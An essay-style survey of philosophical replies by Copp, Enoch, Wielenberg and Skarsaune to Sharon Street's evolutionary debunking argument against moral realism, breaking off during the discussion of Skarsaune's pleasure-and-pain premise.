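# Third-factor replies to evolutionary debunking of moral realism: Copp, Enoch, Wielenberg and Skarsaune

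## Street's Darwinian dilemma and the option it left out (2006)

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge that view by appealing to the way natural selection shaped our moral beliefs. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) presents the version that most later writers discuss. David Copp, David Enoch, Erik Wielenberg and Knut Olav Skarsaune answered her between 2008 and 2011. Each relied on a claim about what is good or right that, if true, would explain why evolved moral beliefs tend to be true even though selection never favoured them for their truth. Philosophers call such answers third-factor explanations, and still disagree about whether a realist is entitled to use them.

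Debunking arguments also arise outside ethics. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane 2011) sets out their usual form, which has two premises. The causal premise is that a certain process explains why someone holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth. For example, someone who learns that her belief came from a coin flip ought to give it up. What she learns is a defeater, information that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have, though it does not show that her belief is false.

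Street uses this form of argument against realism. She thinks it implausible that most of our beliefs about value are mistaken, and argues that realism, combined with evolutionary biology, leads to that result. She concludes that we should give up realism and keep the beliefs.

### What realists hold

Normative truths are truths about what is good, right or wrong, or about what someone has reason to do. Street calls them "evaluative" truths in her 2006 paper and switches to the more common "normative" in later papers. She defines a normative realist as someone who holds that at least some of these truths are independent of all our evaluative attitudes. For her, these attitudes include desires, approval and disapproval, considered judgements, and the unreflective feeling that something calls for a response.

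This independence requires more than the possibility of being wrong about one's own reasons, which many antirealists accept. A constructivist, for example, may hold that what I have reason to do depends on which of my judgements would survive if I brought them all into harmony, so a hasty judgement of mine can easily be false. The view is still antirealist, because the truth ultimately depends on my attitudes as a whole. In Street's example, a realist holds that Hitler was morally depraved, and that this would remain true whatever stance we or Hitler took towards it after any amount of reflection.

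Realists disagree about what kind of fact Hitler's depravity is. Naturalists, such as Nicholas Sturgeon, think that normative facts are identical with natural facts or constituted by them, roughly as water is H2O. Being depraved would then consist in having a certain kind of psychology, and depravity could cause things as other psychological facts do. Non-naturalists, such as Russ Shafer-Landau, think it is a further, irreducibly normative fact that plays no part in causing anything. Street's most direct target is non-naturalism, but she argues separately that naturalists who are realists in her sense face the same problem about which natural facts are the normative ones.

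### The empirical premise

Street begins by claiming that natural selection has had a tremendous influence on the content of human normative judgements. People almost everywhere think that they have reason to do what promotes their survival and what helps their relatives. The opposite judgements are conceivable, but a creature that held them would, other things equal, walk off cliffs and attack its own young, and it would leave few descendants to inherit its outlook. The judgements we actually find are therefore the ones that selection would lead us to expect. Street adds that chimpanzees seem to share some of the underlying tendencies, such as an inclination to help another chimpanzee that has groomed them or given them food.

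Street argues that selection shaped our evaluative judgements indirectly, through what she calls basic evaluative tendencies. These are unreflective, non-linguistic pulls to experience one thing as calling for another. A bird that feels drawn to feed its chicks has a simple version. Street thinks these tendencies were heritable over most of our history, whereas whether someone accepts the sentence "one ought to help those who help you" probably owes little to genes. Selection needs heritable variation, so it acted on the tendencies, which in turn shaped the judgements people made once they had language and could reflect.

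The second link is loose, since people can notice an inclination and reject it. Street needs only the counterfactual claim that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been very different too, in roughly corresponding ways. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about infanticide would presumably be different. Street calls the evolutionary story speculative and makes her whole argument conditional on the facts being roughly as she describes. The premise is modest enough that her realist critics have mostly granted it and objected to later steps in her argument.

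### If there is no relation

The dilemma concerns how the realist's independent truths are related to the selective pressures that shaped our judgements. Either there is no relation between the two or there is a relation. (Those labels are safer than "first horn" and "second horn", because Street puts "no relation" first and several of her critics put it second.)

Suppose the way selection shaped our normative judgements had no relation to what is actually good or right. Street compares this with setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. Arriving at the normative truth this way would take extraordinary luck, because many judgements are logically possible and few of them could be correct together. So a realist who denies any relation should expect most of our normative beliefs to be false.

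People have criticised their inherited values for thousands of years, and Street accepts that this reflection has had a large influence. But she denies that it could have corrected the errors evolution would have introduced. We cannot step outside all our normative judgements and compare them with the truth. Someone who asks whether we really owe more to our own children than to strangers has to rely on other normative judgements, perhaps about fairness or need, together with the non-normative facts. If all the judgements we started with are unrelated to the truth, so are the ones we use to test them. Reflection can then make our values more consistent, but Street sees no reason why it should make them more accurate.

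Street argues that this reasoning does not undermine science, even though scientific beliefs are also tested against one another. In science, we have no comparable reason to think that most of the beliefs we started with are wrong, because the best explanation of why our ancestors formed beliefs about fires and predators includes actual fires and predators.

Berker points out in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* (2014) that Street dismisses the sceptical outcome without arguing against it. Strictly, then, a successful dilemma would show that either realism is false or we know very little about what is good or right. A realist who wants to keep moral knowledge therefore still has to resist the argument.

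### If there is a relation

Street thinks the realist does better to say there is a relation. The obvious candidate is what she calls the tracking account, on which our ancestors survived and reproduced better because they could grasp normative truths. Derek Parfit made a similar suggestion to her in correspondence, that selection may have favoured our ability to respond to reasons just as it favoured speed in cheetahs.

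Street treats the tracking account as a scientific hypothesis about why a trait spread, so she compares it with a rival, the adaptive link account. On this rival account, an evaluative judgement links a circumstance to a response, much as a reflex links touching a hot surface to withdrawing the hand. The judgement that we have reason to help those who have helped us links receiving help to giving it back. If returning favours aided reproduction, the tendency to make that judgement would spread whether or not the judgement was true. Street argues that the adaptive link account is better than the tracking account in three respects.

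- **Parsimony.** The adaptive link account explains the spread of a judgement by the behaviour it prompted. The tracking account needs all of that and independent normative truths besides.
- **Clarity.** It is easy to see why noticing a fire helps an animal to survive. It is much harder to see why grasping an irreducibly normative truth would, since nobody can fall over such a truth or be eaten by it. Truth in general is no guarantee of usefulness: for most organisms, an ability to detect electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies would cost energy and bring no benefit.
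- **Explanatory power.** People tend to favour their own group over outsiders, even though many of them decide on reflection that outsiders count equally. The adaptive link account has an explanation, namely that favouring one's group directed help towards relatives and likely reciprocators. A defender of the tracking account cannot say that we evolved this tendency because it is correct. Nor does the tracking account shed much light on judgements that nobody makes, such as that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. It is true that this judgement is false, but that does not tell us why people lack it.

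This part of the argument has held up fairly well. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism* (2011), considers it probably sound because parents who believe they have a duty to care for their children will leave more descendants. Believing it only if, and because, it is true would add nothing to that advantage. But Artiga, in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015), argues that the three main objections to the tracking relation all fail.

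The adaptive link account also has gaps. Berker asks why, if normative judgements were useful only for the behaviour they prompted, we did not evolve the motives alone. Street had noticed this question and guessed that judgement allows more flexible behaviour than reflexes do. Some judgements also seem to come with no motive, such as the judgement that I am permitted but not required to do something. Berker's criticisms give us reason to expect that the full evolutionary explanation will be messier than Street's sketch, but not that it will include normative truth, which the tracking account requires.

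### The missing option

After rejecting the tracking account, Street still has to show that realists can offer no other relation between selection and normative truths. Her argument takes about a page. Realists hold that normative truths are independent of our attitudes. So, she reasons, if selection shaped those attitudes without distorting them, it must somehow have tracked the truths: "There is no other way to go." In a note she mentions another possibility, that normative truths depend on our attitudes, and observes that anyone who accepts it has become an antirealist. She separately addresses the suggestions that moral insight is a by-product of some other capacity and that the badness of pain is an exception.

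Berker finds an equivocation in this step. In the broad sense, selection "tracked" the truth if it tended to bring our judgements into line with the truth. In the narrow sense, it must have done so *because* true judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce. A realist who asserts a relation is committed to tracking in the broad sense, but Street's scientific objections all concern the narrow sense. She has therefore not ruled out that selection pushed us towards the truth for some other reason. On Berker's reading, Street seems to recognise this in a 2008 paper, but in 2009 and 2011 she again writes as though the narrow account were the only one available.

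Two things can match without either explaining the other. Two clocks in different rooms show the same time all day because one radio signal sets both, so their agreement is neither a coincidence nor the influence of one clock on the other. Enoch, in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), treats the realist's problem as one of this kind, that of explaining a correlation between normative beliefs and independent normative truths. He borrows the old phrase "pre-established harmony" for the solution.

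The clock comparison needs adjusting because the signal causes both readings, whereas on a non-naturalist view nothing causes normative truths in that way. Berker suggests that the link between the third factor and the normative truth need not be causal. When we say that an act was wrong because it hurt someone, we mean that it was wrong in virtue of the hurt, not that the hurt caused the wrongness. So a single factor might help a belief spread, by making it useful, and also help make it true. Robert Nozick had already described such a case in 1981, proposing that ethical behaviour aids reproduction "through the very aspects that make it ethical", such as helping one's children or not harming others.

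With X standing for whatever a particular author chooses, the general form of a third-factor explanation is this:

1. Selection favoured beliefs that promote X.
2. X is good. (This is the bridge premise.)
3. So the beliefs that selection favoured tend to be true.

To see how the third line follows, let X be the survival of one's children. Parents who believed they had reason to feed their children generally fed them, and more of those children survived. If it is good that one's children survive, then there is reason to do what keeps them alive, which includes feeding them. The belief is therefore true, although its truth played no part in its spread.

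The first line is consistent with Street's biology and is almost a summary of the adaptive link account, so a realist who argues this way can accept her whole case against the tracking account. The conclusion is also only about a tendency. X need not be the only good thing or the greatest, and a realist can concede that some evolved judgements, such as the preference for one's own group, are false, provided there are not too many.

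The realist's explanation depends on the bridge premise, which is an addition to Street's picture. If X were worthless, selection would have run the same course, and beliefs that counted X as good would have spread just as widely but been false. The bridge premise is also a normative belief, very likely one that selection helped to give us. Street later called these explanations question-begging for this reason, since their premise is acceptable only to someone who already trusts the beliefs in dispute.

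## Copp and Enoch: what societies need and what promotes survival (2008 to 2010)

David Copp published the earliest of the four replies, *Darwinian Skepticism about Moral Realism*, in 2008. His bridge premise is a whole theory of moral truth, the society-centred theory, which he first set out in a 1995 book.

Copp's theory starts from the needs of societies. A society will not last long unless its members are physically safe, get along well enough to cooperate, and live in peace with their neighbours. How well it meets these needs depends partly on its moral code, the standards that its members generally accept and teach to their children. On this theory, an act is wrong, roughly, if the best code for the society would forbid it. The best code is the one whose "currency", or general acceptance, would do the most to enable the society to meet its needs.

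A whole society can therefore be mistaken about morality. Suppose its members approve of blood feuds but would be safer and cooperate more under a code that forbade them. Feuding is then wrong in that society even if nobody there thinks so. Its wrongness consists in a fact about what would work, and evidence can bear on such facts. So in *Morality in a Natural World* (2007), Copp calls himself a moral naturalist and compares moral properties with meteorological and economic ones.

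### Quasi-tracking

Copp accepts Street's adaptive link account, on which normative judgements spread because of the behaviour they prompted. *Darwinism and Moral Realism*, a discussion of his reply, describes him as combining that account with an amended version of the tracking account. He calls the result quasi-tracking. Selection favoured moral beliefs that helped groups meet their needs, and if the society-centred theory is true, such beliefs tend to approximate the moral truth.

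Reciprocity, one of Street's own examples, shows how this is supposed to work:

1. Our ancestors did better if they felt that a favour called for a favour in return, because others then went on helping them. The tendency spread for that reason, whether or not anyone had a duty to return favours.
2. A society whose members return favours can keep up cooperation, for instance by sharing food in bad seasons, and cooperation is among the things it needs.
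3. The code that would best serve the society therefore very probably tells people to return favours.
4. If the society-centred theory is true, it follows that failing to return a favour is wrong, other things equal.
5. So the belief that selection encouraged is true, or close to the truth.

The last step allows for error. Street's list of widespread judgements also includes one that deliberate harm is a reason to shun the person responsible or seek their punishment. Selection may have given us a desire for personal revenge, whereas the best code for a large society would probably leave punishment to courts. The evolved belief would then be right that wrongdoers should be punished but wrong about who should punish them. Copp needs our starting beliefs to be close enough to the truth for reflection to improve them.

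This is a third-factor explanation, although Copp's naturalism gives it an unusual form. The third factor is a kind of behaviour's contribution to meeting a society's needs. That contribution helps explain why the belief spread, and it also makes the belief true, because on Copp's theory being morally required consists in a relation to those needs. Copp does not have to claim that our ancestors were selected for working out which code would be best. In Berker's terms, selection tracked moral truth in the broad sense of bringing our beliefs into line with it, not in the narrow sense that Street attacked.

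I expect a biologist would question the step from individuals to societies, since kin selection and reciprocal altruism explain how a tendency benefits individuals and their relatives.

A disposition to cheat when nobody is watching could benefit the individual but harm the society. Copp also proposes a cultural mechanism. He holds that societies cope better with their problems to the extent that their members have true moral beliefs, and that societies that cope better tend to thrive, so the morality children learn should improve over time.

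Gampel, in a review of *Morality in a Natural World*, doubts this. A society might thrive because its members believe something false, such as that outsiders deserve no moral consideration, and Gampel suspects that most societies have thrived this way. Copp would then have to accept either that success is a poor guide to moral truth or that the belief about outsiders is true. Copp can reply that peace with neighbours is itself a social need, but a society strong enough to conquer its neighbours may not need peace with them. Gampel concludes that the strategy works only if the account of social needs and the actual history turn out exactly right, and adds that Copp meant only to sketch it. Sterelny and Fraser (2017) later developed a related naturalism, on which moral facts are facts about cooperation and our moral beliefs track them only in part.

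### Which natural facts are the normative ones?

Street had considered naturalist replies in 2006. A naturalist may say that if normative facts are natural facts, noticing them is no more mysterious than noticing fires or cliffs. Street answers that the difficulty then lies in finding out which natural facts are the normative ones.

Street first sets aside naturalists whose answer depends on our attitudes. Peter Railton, for example, identifies a person's good with what she would want herself to want if fully informed. If Ann's attitudes changed enough, her long life would stop being part of her good, so Street classes the view as antirealist. She does the same with views that use our actual attitudes to fix what "good" refers to, once and for all. Another community could use its own attitudes to fix what its word refers to. The two communities would then mean different things by "good",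 and neither would be mistaken.

The remaining naturalists think the identity between normative and natural facts holds whatever our attitudes are. Copp seems to be one of them, since a society's need for safety does not lapse when its members stop valuing safety. Street asks how such naturalists could discover the identity. Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink say we must rely on our best moral theory. We begin with judgements we are sure of, such as that Hitler was depraved, and work out which natural features account for them. But selection has shaped those judgements too, so the Darwinian dilemma returns. If selection had no relation to the true identity, we may have settled on the wrong natural facts. If it had a relation, Street thinks the realist must say our ancestors were selected for grasping the identity, and it is even harder to see how grasping something so esoteric would have helped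 them reproduce.

Against Copp, I think, only part of this argument works.

Copp does not need anyone to have evolved a grasp of the society-centred theory. People knew a good deal about water before they knew any chemistry, and Copp thinks they can likewise know about morality without knowing the theory. As Gampel explains, Copp holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs, even when the believer has no idea what makes them true. It is harder to explain why anyone should accept the theory. If someone else identified wrongness with causing suffering, Copp would have to argue that his own theory fits our considered moral judgements better, and so rely on judgements that selection influenced. In her 2008 reply, Street charged him with begging the question in this way.

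### Street's verdict on Copp's realism

*Reply to Copp* also concludes, more surprisingly, that Copp's view is not normative realism in the sense that the Darwinian dilemma targets. According to Berker, Street now requires a realist to hold that some attitude-independent truths concern what a person has reason to do *simpliciter*, not merely what morality or etiquette requires.

Copp does not claim that much for morality. He distinguishes three grades of normativity:

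- **Generic.** Moral claims recommend or forbid things in virtue of their content, as claims about etiquette also do.
- **Motivational.** Any rational person who thinks that morality requires something of her is motivated to do it.
- **Authoritative.** Morality gives everyone objective reasons to act, perhaps reasons that override all others.

Copp argues that a naturalist could account for any of the three kinds of normativity, but that morality has only the generic kind. Street can therefore accept all his facts about which code would best serve a society and still ask why anyone should follow it. Similarly, it is a fact that certain ways of eating soup are bad manners, and few antirealists see that as a threat to their view.

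This verdict is closer to a concession than a refutation. Street's 2006 definition of realism did not mention reasons *simpliciter*, and her list of normative truths included truths about what is morally right or wrong. Copp's theory appears to satisfy that definition. Berker thinks it is a mistake to add a requirement about reasons *simpliciter*, because a philosopher could believe in objective and subjective "oughts", both independent of our attitudes, while denying that any single "ought" combines them. Such a philosopher is surely some kind of realist. If the dilemma does not apply to Copp's theory, it fails to rule out at least one view on which moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.

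Still, Street's two answers are stronger together than separately. If the society-centred theory is meant to settle how we have reason to live, her question about how we could know this still applies. If it only describes which codes would serve which needs, it avoids her question but leaves open what most people want a moral theory to settle. Neither possibility shows that the theory is false. Copp set out to defend moral realism, and he may be content with what Street concedes.

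### Enoch's version of the challenge

David Enoch wants to keep the authority that Copp gives up. He defends a form of non-naturalism that he calls robust realism, so he cannot say that being good consists in promoting survival or meeting a society's needs. He has to connect our beliefs with the normative truths in some other way. He proposed one in 2010 and developed it in chapter 7 of his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011).

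Enoch first looks for the strongest form of the epistemological objection to his own view. The objection developed from a puzzle about mathematics, and Lutz recounts the puzzle's history in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that if knowing a fact requires a causal connection with it, nobody can know anything about numbers, because numbers cause nothing. Most philosophers now reject that requirement, partly because it seems to rule out knowledge of the future, so Hartry Field restated the puzzle without it. In his example, someone's beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are nearly all true, although nothing connects them with the village. We would not accept this without an explanation, whatever we thought knowledge was.

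Enoch applies Field's reasoning to normative beliefs. A realist who is not a sceptic thinks that when we accept a normative judgement it is very often true, and that when we reject one it is very often false. People usually explain a correlation like this by showing that one side is responsible for the other. But our beliefs cannot be responsible for the truths, which are independent of them, and the truths cannot be responsible for our beliefs, since they cause nothing. The realist therefore seems to have no explanation for a striking correlation.

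The advantage of this formulation is that a realist cannot escape it by disputing a theory of knowledge or justification. Faraci (2012), in a review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, praises Enoch for this and says it also makes his eventual answer more powerful. The challenge does not depend on evolution, which comes in only with Enoch's solution. Faraci finds this ironic, since other philosophers were using evolution to make the challenge.

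Lutz considers an unexplained correlation a defect in a theory of what the world contains, rather than a challenge about knowledge, and he denies that it is the strongest challenge. He compares it to the complaint that non-naturalists cannot explain why two situations alike in all natural respects must also be alike morally. He thinks the most serious objection is that knowledge does require a fact to help explain our belief in it, directly or indirectly, and that non-natural facts cannot do this. If Lutz is right, Enoch could explain the correlation and still need an account of moral knowledge. But Lutz's description of the challenge fits Enoch's proposal to treat it as one defect to weigh among others.

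### A pre-established harmony

Enoch's explanation needs only a modest normative premise, that survival is at least somewhat good. It may be good only because it makes other good things possible, rather than in itself. He does not claim that it outweighs other goods or that it is good in every case, since the survival of a few very wicked creatures might be bad. If survival is not quite what selection promotes, he is willing to substitute whatever selection does tend to bring about, or something closely connected with that.

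The argument then runs as follows:

1. Selection tends to produce creatures that do what promotes their survival.
2. Normative beliefs influence behaviour, so selection shaped ours in the direction of valuing what promotes survival.
3. Survival is at least somewhat good.
4. So there is usually some reason to do what promotes it.
5. Our normative beliefs are therefore in line with the normative truths at least some of the time, and more often than chance would lead us to expect.

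This is the pre-established harmony described in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, and it has no designer. The third premise, Enoch's bridge premise, gives the reason to think that selection pushed our beliefs in a largely good direction.

A person's beliefs about promise-keeping, fair taxation or the treatment of animals are only distantly related to a concern for survival. Enoch first replies that the correlation between our moral beliefs and the moral truths is weaker than the challenge suggests, since no realist thinks that we are always right, and a weak correlation needs only a modest explanation. He also relies on reasoning to extend and correct what selection gave us. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), his view is that a fallible way of forming judgements can become more accurate over time as people remove inconsistencies and draw analogies.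 For example, someone who starts out thinking that her own child's pain matters may find no relevant difference between that pain and the pain of a stranger's child.

Street had argued that reflection of this kind amounts to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools, but her argument assumed that selection and normative truth are unrelated. If some of our starting beliefs are true for the reason Enoch gives, reflection can build on them, though it is less clear how far. Reasoning towards consistency removes whichever beliefs fit badly with the rest, so if most of our starting beliefs were false, it might well remove the true ones. In a comment, a reader of Philosophical Disquisitions raised the related worry that deliberation would refine a specifically human morality and so might carry us further from the independent truth. Enoch's appeal to reasoning therefore depends on a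 fairly substantial initial overlap between our beliefs and the truth, which "survival is at least somewhat good" does not obviously guarantee.

### The luck that remains

Enoch explains why our beliefs match the truths by saying that what selection "aims" at is good. But this leaves unexplained why selection aims at something good. Selection aims at survival, and survival is good, but neither fact explains the other. Enoch concedes that this is still somewhat miraculous, and offers three considerations to make it seem less so.

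One reply is that it is unclear whether things could have gone otherwise, because it is hard to see how natural selection could have favored anything very different from survival and reproduction. This helps explain only one side of the match between what selection favors and what is good. A realist who thinks that basic normative truths are necessary can add that survival could not have failed to be good. But someone may reasonably wonder whether survival *is* among the things that are necessarily good, and the necessity of the true answer does not tell us what it is.

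Enoch also points out that he has replaced many coincidences with one. Before, the realist had to explain why each belief matched a truth. Now there is a single match to explain, between what selection promotes and something good. If twenty beliefs each had an independent one-in-two chance of being true, the chance that all twenty were true would be less than one in a million, whereas a single match at the same odds would be unremarkable. But the comparison assumes that the remaining match was fairly likely. Street would deny this, because she thinks survival is just one of an enormous range of things that could conceivably have been good.

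The third consideration is that other abilities shaped by selection, such as mathematical reasoning, also depend on this kind of luck, so realists about value are no worse off than anyone else. Philosophical Disquisitions expresses doubt that the cases are alike. The physical world seems to have a mathematical structure, and we interact with it, so it is not very surprising that our mathematical beliefs are roughly right. There is no equally obvious reason to expect the conditions of survival to have a moral structure.

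Enoch does not try to remove all the luck, because he does not think that philosophers can prove or refute such theories outright. He proposes to compare them by what he calls plausibility points. Some facts may have no explanation, so an unexplained match does not refute realism. Realism loses some points for it, and the harmony explanation reduces the loss. Realism also loses points because, as he accepts elsewhere in the book, certain basic connections between natural and moral properties have no explanation. It gains points from his positive arguments, especially the argument that we cannot deliberate about what to do without committing ourselves to irreducible normative truths.

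Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, finds Enoch's account "starkly incredible". When Lenman decides to make chicken sandwiches before a long drive on Christmas Day, because the shops will be shut, he takes himself to be responding to reasons. On Enoch's view, these reasons never affect him. He is guided instead by beliefs that blind evolutionary processes produced and reflection refined, and these beliefs are roughly right only because evolution's metaphorical aim happens to be good.

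Enoch has to reply by comparing his view with its rivals. He can agree that the story sounds odd and that the remaining luck counts against it, and then ask whether any rival does better overall. Lenman allows that if there were compelling grounds for robust realism, we might have to believe the story, but he denies that there are any. He describes an activity just like deliberation, except that its standards come entirely from our own deep and considered concerns, and argues that it would feel no different from what we do now and could go well or badly in the same way. If Lenman is right, deliberation does not commit us to irreducible normative truths, and Enoch loses much of the support that was supposed to outweigh the luck.

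Faraci makes a similar point on behalf of naturalists. They can accept Enoch's arguments that morality is objective and that deliberation needs normative truths, so their view gains most of the same support. Enoch rejects naturalism mainly because normative facts seem "just too different" from natural ones. A naturalist who does not share that intuition does not have to explain why our beliefs match facts that cause nothing.

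## Wielenberg and Skarsaune: rights, pleasure and pain (2010 to 2011)

Enoch's premise that survival is good leaves him with an unexplained match between what selection promotes and what is good. Erik Wielenberg, also a non-naturalist, chose a third factor that makes part of the match easier to explain. In *On the Evolutionary Debunking of Morality* (2010), he appealed to the cognitive faculties that a creature needs to have certain moral beliefs. He defended the same account in *Robust Ethics* (2014) and ended the book by asking how much luck is left.

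### Rights and the ability to believe in them

Wielenberg's main example is the belief that one has rights, which he pictures as barriers that other people may not cross. In the book review *Wielenberg, Erik. Robust Ethics*, Suikkanen (2016) explains how such a belief might have evolved. People who think that nobody may kill or torture them or their relatives have a motive to resist anyone who tries. Others then cross the barriers less often, so the believers are more likely to survive. This explanation doesn't require anyone to actually have rights, so Street could accept it as an instance of the adaptive link account.

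Wielenberg adds a claim about what gives people rights:

1. The concept of a right is demanding, so a creature that believes it has rights must have certain sophisticated cognitive faculties.
2. If there are rights at all, any creature with those faculties has them. (This is the bridge premise.)
3. So, if there are rights at all, any creature that believes it has rights is correct.
4. The same faculties, together with the advantage of resisting attack, explain why human beings came to hold the belief.
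5. The match between the belief and the truth is therefore no accident, although the rights did nothing to produce the belief.

Anyone who believes that they can think is right, for a similar reason. In both cases, a person could not hold the belief without having what makes it true.

The faculties cause the belief in the ordinary way, but their link to rights is different. Wielenberg holds that having the faculties necessarily *makes* someone a bearer of rights. The rights themselves have no effects, and Cuneo, in another review, *Robust Ethics*, points out that it would greatly help non-naturalists if moral knowledge were possible on those terms. Wielenberg compares the making relation to the relation between God's willing something and its coming about. Suikkanen complains that this explains little, since nobody knows how divine causation is supposed to work. The complaint is fair against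 Wielenberg's metaphysics, but it weakens his answer to Street less, since anyone who thinks that people have rights because of some feature of theirs already accepts a link of this kind.

Wielenberg extends his argument to the rights of others by appealing to the habit of treating like cases alike, which he thinks is useful to creatures that have it. Someone who thinks she has rights because of her essential nature, and who sees that a stranger shares that nature, will conclude that the stranger has rights too. Her conclusion is true if the stranger has the relevant faculties. Newborn babies are a harder case because they cannot yet form beliefs about rights. The bridge premise states only one way of having rights, so it does not imply that babies lack them, but it does not support the common belief that they have them either.

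Suikkanen doubts that rights depend on these faculties, and suggests that we may have rights because we can feel or because we can plan. People who believe that they have rights can also feel and plan, so their belief would still be true. But the explanation would change, because the faculties that produce the belief would no longer be what makes it true. Suikkanen also asks whether the ability to think about goodness could make anything good. It is hard to see how it could, so the account does not extend easily beyond rights.

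Wielenberg's conclusion is modest enough to withstand this. He attacks the thesis that a moral belief cannot be knowledge if it has an evolutionary explanation, and one counterexample would refute that thesis. The belief in one's own rights is a counterexample if there are rights and if a reliably formed true belief counts as knowledge. Suikkanen thinks that Wielenberg adopts this reliabilist view of knowledge too quickly. Wielenberg offers his evolutionary story only as a possible one, and he does not try to prove that there are rights. He may assume that there are, because he is answering people who say that we would lack moral knowledge even if there were moral truths. *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, from Moral Apologetics, criticises him on behalf of theism but allows him this assumption.

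### Could moral insight be a by-product?

Street had considered a similar suggestion in 2006. A realist might say that selection never favoured the ability to grasp normative truths, which is instead a by-product of another ability. The same seems true of the ability to do astrophysics, which nobody thinks selection favoured directly.

Street calls the other ability capacity C and asks how its evolution was related to the normative truths. If there was no relation, then C happened to give rise to an ability attuned to exactly the truths the realist believes in. Evolution produces many by-products, but Street thinks this ability would be too complex and specialised to be an accidental one. Nobody would believe that the human eye in its present form arose as a side effect of selection for something unrelated. If there was a relation, Street thinks C must already have included some basic ability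 to grasp normative truths, much as astrophysics builds on a basic ability to model our surroundings. The realist then has to explain that basic ability, and can only use the tracking account to do so.

In a note, Street allows that the first rudiments of an eye might have been a by-product that selection later improved. A realist could say the same about moral insight, but that would return to the tracking account, since selection would have improved the insight because it grasped normative truths.

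Wielenberg can agree with all of this, because he does not suppose that we have anything like an eye that detects rights. He has in mind faculties such as reason, which could have been useful for many purposes. These faculties make it true that their possessors have rights, which is a kind of relation to the normative truth that Street did not consider. Her comparison with the eye is persuasive when the realist needs an ability to detect many independent facts, but much less so when the believer's own nature guarantees the fact.

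### How much luck is left

*Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 3)*, from Moral Apologetics, argues that the faculties guarantee that a person has rights, but not that she believes she has them. Someone might have the faculties needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a famously hard result in mathematics, without believing that she could prove it. Similarly, some people use the same faculties as everyone else to deny that anyone has moral rights.

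These examples show that Wielenberg needs selection to have pushed people towards believing in rights rather than denying them. They do not show that someone who believes she has rights could be mistaken, because the people in them are missing a truth. *Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 4)*, from Moral Apologetics, quotes Darwin's remark that if we had evolved more like bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If the brothers were clever enough to think about rights, they would have rights on Wielenberg's view, and their sisters' belief would be false.

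Wielenberg discusses this possibility at the end of *Robust Ethics*. He holds that the basic moral truths are necessary, so any luck must come from our psychology. How lucky we are depends on whether the laws of nature would have allowed creatures to evolve with moral principles radically different from ours. He describes a hypothesis, Extreme Specificity, on which the laws ensure that any creature able to form moral beliefs has all and only the true moral principles. If this hypothesis were true and the laws were also necessary, there would be no luck at all. Wielenberg thinks Extreme Specificity is false, but that the truth may be closer to it than some philosophers have suggested. He is agnostic about how lucky we are to have moral knowledge.

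He is right that we cannot show moral bees to be possible just by imagining them. Real bees do not make moral judgements, and evolution has produced few creatures that do, so we have little evidence about what others would be like. But human societies have disagreed about slavery and infanticide, so the laws of nature evidently allow considerable variation in moral principles. Agnosticism also falls short of the explanation Street asked for.

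Moral Apologetics finds it just as astonishing that a universe without purposes produced creatures with rights. Wielenberg treats the luck of our existing as a separate issue, which seems correct. Street asks whether our normative beliefs are likely to be true given that we exist, however unlikely our existence was.

### If pleasure is good

Skarsaune removes more of the luck than Wielenberg does by choosing a kind of value that evolution could bring about. His argument depends on a claim he calls P: "Pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad." He means that pleasure is good, and pain bad, for the person who feels it. If an event would give me pleasure, that is a reason for *me* to bring it about, and P leaves open whether it is a reason for anyone else. "Usually" allows only rare exceptions.

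Skarsaune argues, without asserting P, that a realist can accept what follows whether P is true or false. He therefore supposes his bridge premise rather than claiming to know it. Philosophers dispute whether this frees him from the charge of begging the question.

Suppose first that P is true. People tend to pursue what they enjoy, and Skarsaune considers it uncontroversial that this general trait evolved. Ancestors who enjoyed nutritious food, sex, social status and the welfare of their children pursued these things more vigorously and left more offspring. The tendency to enjoy them therefore spread, so far as it was heritable. People also tend to judge that the things they enjoy are good, so selection shaped their normative beliefs by shaping what they enjoy. If pleasure is usually good, those beliefs tend to be true.

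On Enoch's account, selection happened to favour something that was good anyway. Skarsaune holds instead that almost anything selection led us to value in this way would have become good for us, because we would have enjoyed it. He says that evolution created the value and the attitude together, but it did so only by settling which things are pleasant. If pleasure is good, that fact is independent of evolution.

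An intelligent species might live on a diet short of iron and get what it needs by licking rusty rocks. Individuals that enjoyed the taste would lick more rust, stay healthier and have more young, so their descendants would love rust and think that an afternoon of licking it was time well spent. If P is true, they would be right, since they enjoy it and their enjoyment is good for them. A neighbouring species for which iron is poisonous might evolve to find the taste disgusting and believe that licking rust is bad for its members. That belief would also be true, and neither species would need luck to form true beliefs about whether licking rust is good or bad for it.

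The two species would be mistaken only if they generalised. If the rust-lickers thought that rust was good even for creatures that hated it, P would not support that belief.

A more serious limit concerns how the rust-lickers treat others. Suppose they also enjoy driving weaker neighbours away from the best rocks, because ancestors who enjoyed it got more iron. P implies that their enjoyment is usually good for them, but it does not settle whether they may drive the neighbours away, or what they owe them afterwards. Similarly, if I enjoy seeing my children do well, P gives me a reason to help them, but it does not show that I *owe* them help. Skarsaune's argument therefore supports beliefs about our own good much more than beliefs about how to treat one another, which are the ones most people have in mind when they talk about morality.

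### If pleasure is not good

Now suppose P is false because pleasure is not usually good for those who feel it. Then we are wrong to think that we have more reason to eat food we like than food we dislike, or that opera lovers have more reason to go to the opera than people who hate it. If pain is not usually bad for the person in pain, we are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take aspirin, or that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic.

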